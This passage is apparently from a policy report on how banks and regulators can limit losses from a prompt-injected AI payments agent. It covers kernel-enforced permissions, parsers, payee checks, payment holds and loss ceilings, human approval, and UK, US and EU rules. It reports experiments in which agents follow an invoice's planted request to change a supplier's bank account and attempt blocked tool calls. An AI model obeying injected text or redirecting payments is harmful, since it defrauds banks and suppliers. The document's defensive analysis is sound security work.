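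Broad coverage still gives an examiner more grounds to question a bank than the US exclusion does. A UK examiner can ask for the payments agent's entry in the model inventory and the validator's report. If the report describes no attempt to redirect the agent, the examiner can cite the expectation in SS1/23 that reviewers do additional testing "as necessary" to identify a model's limitations. The bank could answer that it hadn't considered such testing necessary. That would be a weak answer for an agent that reads outside email and can send money, but nothing in SS1/23 rules it out.

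## Which controls limit the damage, and does any rule require them?

A bank can limit the damage from a redirected agent without making the language model harder to fool. These controls run in ordinary software or depend on people, so they still work when the model follows an attacker's instruction. Payment departments used most of them long before AI. No rule requires all of them for the hypothetical bank's payments agent, and the most detailed advice on agents is voluntary.

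### Narrow permissions

Limiting an agent to the tools it needs for a task prevents it from misusing the others. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, tested this on AgentDojo's banking tasks and a set of workplace chat tasks. seL4 is a small kernel, the core program that controls what other programs on a computer may do. Alhindi set it to let the agent call only the functions that each task needed. The model could still see the other functions and tried to call them 2,095 times under attack, but the kernel blocked every attempt. The attack success rate fell from 48% to 7%.

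The effect on usefulness is less certain. With no attack under way, the agent finished 68% of its tasks when it had every function and 58% when it had only the necessary ones. The test had only 37 such tasks, too few to tell whether the gap reflects a real loss or chance.

The permissions were close to ideal, because Alhindi took them from the benchmark's solution to each task. A bank must set permissions before knowing what the day's invoices will require, so it would probably grant more. Alhindi also used only GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, so the 48% is a poor guide to current models. The kernel's refusals don't depend on the model, though. When Alhindi replaced the model with a script that attempted everything the attacker wanted, the kernel still blocked 73% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

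The hypothetical bank could stop its payments agent from editing suppliers' details or opening customers' records. It has to enforce those limits outside the model, for instance in a gateway that checks each tool call, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends. Instructing the agent not to use a tool is not enough, because prompt injection can override the instruction.

### Keeping the reader apart from the payer

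Meta's "Rule of Two" is a design rule of thumb that an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted text, it can reach private data, and it can change something or send something out. The payments agent has all three.

Dividing the work among several agents may not limit the damage, because text can travel between them. Alhindi built an accounts department of five agents, in which only one read email and only one could pay. Each agent on its own obeyed the Rule of Two. Alhindi then sent the department a genuine invoice with a planted request to change the supplier's bank account. The agents passed the request to the coordinating agent in 23 of 40 runs, and the coordinator changed the account in seven of those.

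Alhindi next replaced the email agent with a parser, an ordinary program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier's name and discards everything else. In another 40 runs, no part of the request reached any agent and no account changed. This was one attack on one set of agents, but the result should hold more widely because the agents never see the sender's wording.

A parser suits invoices because the bank needs only a few fixed fields from them, though staff would have to handle any invoice the parser couldn't read. A parser would be useless for an agent that summarises customers' complaints, so the bank would have to take away that agent's power to act instead.

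Filters that look for suspicious text are more flexible, but they can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, while under attack, finished 78% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with no defence and 34% with an injection detector. The planted text makes some of those tasks impossible by overwriting information the agent needs, but this lowers both figures.

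### Fixed checks on payees and amounts

About half of the attacks that got past the kernel in Alhindi's AgentDojo tests were payments to the attacker. The agent needed permission to use the payment function to pay a bill, but that permission didn't limit who could receive the money. A separate program can check that the account on an invoice matches the one on file for that supplier, and that the total matches an order and a delivery record. It would block the redirected payment regardless of how the invoice was worded.

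Alhindi's accounts department shows the value of such a check and its weakness. The attacker received no money in any run because the agents had approved each invoice with the account on file before the coordinator changed the file. But the seven successful attacks left the wrong account on file, and the next payment to that supplier would have gone there. The payments agent therefore shouldn't be able to edit the list that the bank uses to check it.

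Some designs track where each piece of information came from. One called CaMeL, which Alhindi describes, can refuse a payment if the recipient's details came from an email. But honest suppliers also send new bank details by email, so staff would have to confirm each change, preferably by calling a number already in the bank's records. Matching invoices to purchase orders doesn't cover every payment, because many bills, such as those for electricity, have none.

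### The most the agent can lose

Suppose the bank's payment system accepts at most 50 payments an hour from the agent, and staff notice an attack and stop the agent within four hours. The most it can lose is the largest payment, times the payments per hour, times the hours until someone stops it:

$10,000 × 50 × 4 = $2 million

This figure is a ceiling, since an attacker would reach it only by redirecting every payment at the maximum amount. It holds only if software outside the model enforces both limits, and it excludes other harm, such as leaked data. The agent normally pays about 240 invoices a working day, or 30 an hour, so a limit of 50 an hour would rarely slow it down.

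The four-hour figure is the least dependable. In the earlier example of 40 redirected payments, the bank took two days to notice. An agent running throughout those 48 hours could lose up to $24 million.

If the payment system holds each payment to a new or changed account for 24 hours, staff who discover the attack within 24 hours can cancel all of those payments. After that, the possible loss grows by $500,000 an hour.

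| Hours until staff stop the agent | Maximum loss with no hold | Maximum loss to new accounts with a 24-hour hold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | $2 million | $0 |
| 12 | $6 million | $0 |
| 24 | $12 million | $0 |
| 48 | $24 million | $12 million |

The hold doesn't apply to accounts already on file, so the overall ceiling after four hours is still $2 million if the agent overpays existing suppliers. But the bank knows those suppliers and has a much better chance of getting the money back.

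A one-day hold also achieves little unless staff call the supplier before it ends, because the real supplier might not complain about a missing payment for weeks. If 2% of the agent's 5,000 monthly invoices involve a new or changed account, staff would need to make 100 calls a month, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. A day's delay rarely matters for an invoice due in 30 days, but urgent payments would need an exception.

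The bank could also limit the total the agent pays out each day. If the agent normally pays out $400,000 a day, a limit of $600,000 would seldom interfere with its work and would reduce the most it could pay out in four hours from $2 million to $600,000.

All of these ceilings depend on staff being able to stop the agent at once. Alhindi's design includes a supervisor program that can halt one agent while the others continue, but Alhindi did not measure its performance. A stop also has to cancel pending payments. The main drawback is false alarms, because people have to pay the invoices by hand after each one.

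### How much human approval adds

A redirected agent could not lose money if a person approved every payment and never made a mistake. But no one appears to have published a measurement of how often bank staff catch a redirected agent's payments, so the case for relying on staff approval is weaker than its popularity suggests.

Michael Hsu, who ran the OCC as acting Comptroller from 2021 to 2025, describes coding agents that ask for permission every few seconds and users who soon click "yes" without thinking. He concludes that such approval gives only the appearance of oversight (StationLM interview, *Banks Can't Wait on AI, Former OCC Chief Hsu Says*, 2026). Deloitte warns that high volumes can lead to rubber-stamping and missed anomalies. NCC Group, a security company, argues that human review alone is not a security control, because attackers can use AI-specific techniques that reviewers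 aren't equipped to detect.

These are opinions, and two of them come from companies that sell advice on the problem. But they fit what psychologists have found in other tasks, such as luggage screening, where people miss rare targets more often than common ones. Redirected payments would presumably be very rare. At one minute per invoice, a person would spend four hours a day reviewing the agent's invoices and might approve thousands of good payments before seeing a bad one.

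Even a poor reviewer helps if one catch is enough to stop the agent. If a reviewer catches each bad payment with probability c, independently of the others, the average number that get through before the first catch is (1 − c)/c. That is one payment at c = 50% and nine, or up to $90,000, at c = 10%. But the catches probably aren't independent, because a reviewer who believes a supplier has changed banks will probably approve every later payment to the new account.

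What the reviewer sees also matters, because a familiar supplier and a plausible amount give no sign of trouble on their own. A warning that the account changed yesterday would. If approval were required only for new or changed accounts, the reviewer would have about five payments a day to check instead of 240, and enough time to call each supplier.

Hsu's criticism applies much less to approval of that kind, because he was describing constant requests about small steps. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), from the cyber security agencies of five countries, also recommends approval for high-impact actions. It adds that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise a redirected agent could treat a payment to a thief as routine.

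Hsu prefers automatic checks at every step, citing an online identity company where agents write the code and other agents review it. He admits this takes a lot of computing. For payments, a reviewing agent that reads the same invoice as the paying agent could be redirected by the same text, so a fixed check of the account number is safer and takes less computing.

### Which rules call for these controls?

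The five countries' guidance covers more of these controls than any other text. CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, released it on 1 May with the National Security Agency and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. One of its scenarios resembles the payments agent case. In it, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems and email. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and the agent approves payments without setting off an alarm. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action.

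The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Sending a stranger $10,000 without approval is not a low-risk task. The bank could reduce the risk by letting the agent pay only accounts already on file, or it could consider whether the task needs an agent at all, as the agencies also suggest. The guidance is not binding, so a bank does not break any rule by ignoring it.

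The US financial sector has its own framework, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework. According to Tandem (2026), a software vendor, it came out of a partnership between government and industry that the Treasury announced had concluded in February 2026. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* explains that it adapts a voluntary framework from NIST, the US standards agency, to financial firms. More than 100 financial organisations helped develop it, and it contains 230 "control objectives", each a policy, process or practical step for reducing a risk.

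The number of objectives that apply depends on how far a firm has adopted AI. KPMG contributed to the framework, and its *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026) gives 21 objectives for the earliest of four stages and all 230 for the last. This sensibly spares small firms, but it fits the payments agent poorly because the stage describes the whole organisation. A bank with one powerful agent and little other AI might place itself in an early stage and set most of the objectives aside. That would be doubtful, because autonomous decisions are a feature of the last stage.

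For each objective, the framework's reference guide offers five sample controls and four examples of evidence that the controls work. This is more practical help than SR 26-2 gives for agents. The framework draws on SR 11-7, which regulators rescinded two months after the Treasury's announcement. Firms don't have to use any of the framework (Illinois Lawyer Now, 2026).

Binding law covers only parts of the list. DORA comes closest, because it obliges EU banks to limit system access to what legitimate and approved functions require. This is a general form of narrow permissions, and it should apply to agents as well as employees. Under the US standards on customer information, banks must consider access limits and dual control, which requires two people for a sensitive action, but only to protect customers' data. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system and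 that its overseers know about the tendency to trust machines too much, but paying suppliers isn't a high-risk use under the Act.

| Control | Where it appears | Force for the payments agent |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | DORA; Australian Signals Directorate | Binding in the EU in general terms, advice elsewhere |
| Separate reader and payer | Australian Signals Directorate, as "Reader" and "Actuator" roles | Advice |
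| Payee and amount checks | US duty to safeguard assets, in general terms | No specific check required |
| Limit on the rate of actions | Australian Signals Directorate | Advice |
| Hold on new payees | None of these texts specifically | None |
| Human approval | Australian Signals Directorate; OCC framework for examiners | Advice, or a question from an examiner |
| Ability to stop the agent | NIST's framework; OCC framework for examiners | Voluntary, or a question from an examiner |

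The EU also requires banks to offer to check that a payee's name matches the account before a customer sends a transfer. This duty protects customers' payments, but not the bank when it pays its own bills.

Voluntary texts agree most about stopping an agent. NIST's provision, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *MANAGE-2.4*, calls for mechanisms to deactivate a system that acts outside its intended use and for people clearly responsible for deactivating it. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) again called for live monitoring and a way to halt agents. FINOS, which develops open source software for finance, lists prompt injection and the bypassing of an agent's authorisation among the risks in its framework. None of these texts specifies how quickly a bank must be able to stop an agent, although much of the possible loss depends on that time.

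### Extend validation, engineer security or write binding rules

One proposed remedy is to adapt model risk management, as IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) and the Federal Reserve researchers Nagaraj and Lee suggest. The OCC has not ruled out this approach, since its framework for examiners accepts that some model risk principles "may be instructive", according to Morrison Foerster. The main advantage of the approach is that someone outside the team that built the payments agent could refuse to let it run. A security engineer on that team may know exactly what is wrong but lack the authority to stop the agent.

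The main objection comes from Hsu's interview, in which he calls model risk management a gatekeeping function that works well for single-purpose calculators but poorly for agents that accept open-ended text. The loss calculation partly supports him, because the $2 million ceiling comes from limits that operate every hour the agent runs, and approving the agent once doesn't change them. However, a validator could require those limits as a condition of approval.

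The five countries' agencies want organisations to manage agents within their existing cyber security frameworks, because they see AI systems as fundamentally IT systems. This approach has the best evidence, since the controls that worked in Alhindi's tests are standard security measures. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether a payment is a quantitative estimate.

Hsu's position resembles this camp's but differs from it. He uses the term "trust engineering" for building controls into the software around an agent and making particular people responsible for them. In his essay for the Systemic Risk Centre, he warns that treating AI as just software, just a model or just a supplier's service is a category error. He later recalled asking three banks, within about a week, how they managed what was basically the same product. One treated it as a model, another as software and the third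 as a supplier's service.

Hsu's *How Actionability Can Build Trust in Generative AI* describes three ways for a bank to handle AI: fit it into existing frameworks, combine those frameworks where they overlap, or build a separate one. Hsu doesn't yet think any of these is best for every bank, and he asks regulators to focus on outcomes.

The case for binding rules is that the other two remedies depend on a bank wanting to fix the problem. A bank that understands the risk and accepts it can decline every voluntary control, and US examiners may struggle to object if the likely loss isn't material. Hsu doesn't expect regulation to be the first line of defence, but he expects something to go wrong with AI eventually, and fears that regulators will then turn to model validation and human approval because those controls feel right. He would like banks to write detailed standards first. Banks did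 this after the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in 1998, and regulators in effect adopted the result, though Hsu acknowledges that it took a crisis to get the banks to act.

Detailed rules about agents could go out of date quickly, which is the usual argument against them. A rule about the outcome would last longer. Regulators could require a bank to calculate the most that each agent could lose before staff stopped it, and to justify that figure. But a bank could assume it would notice an attack in four hours when it would take two days, which would make its figure 12 times too low. An examiner could check the assumed time by having the bank plant a harmless test payment and timing how long staff take to find it.
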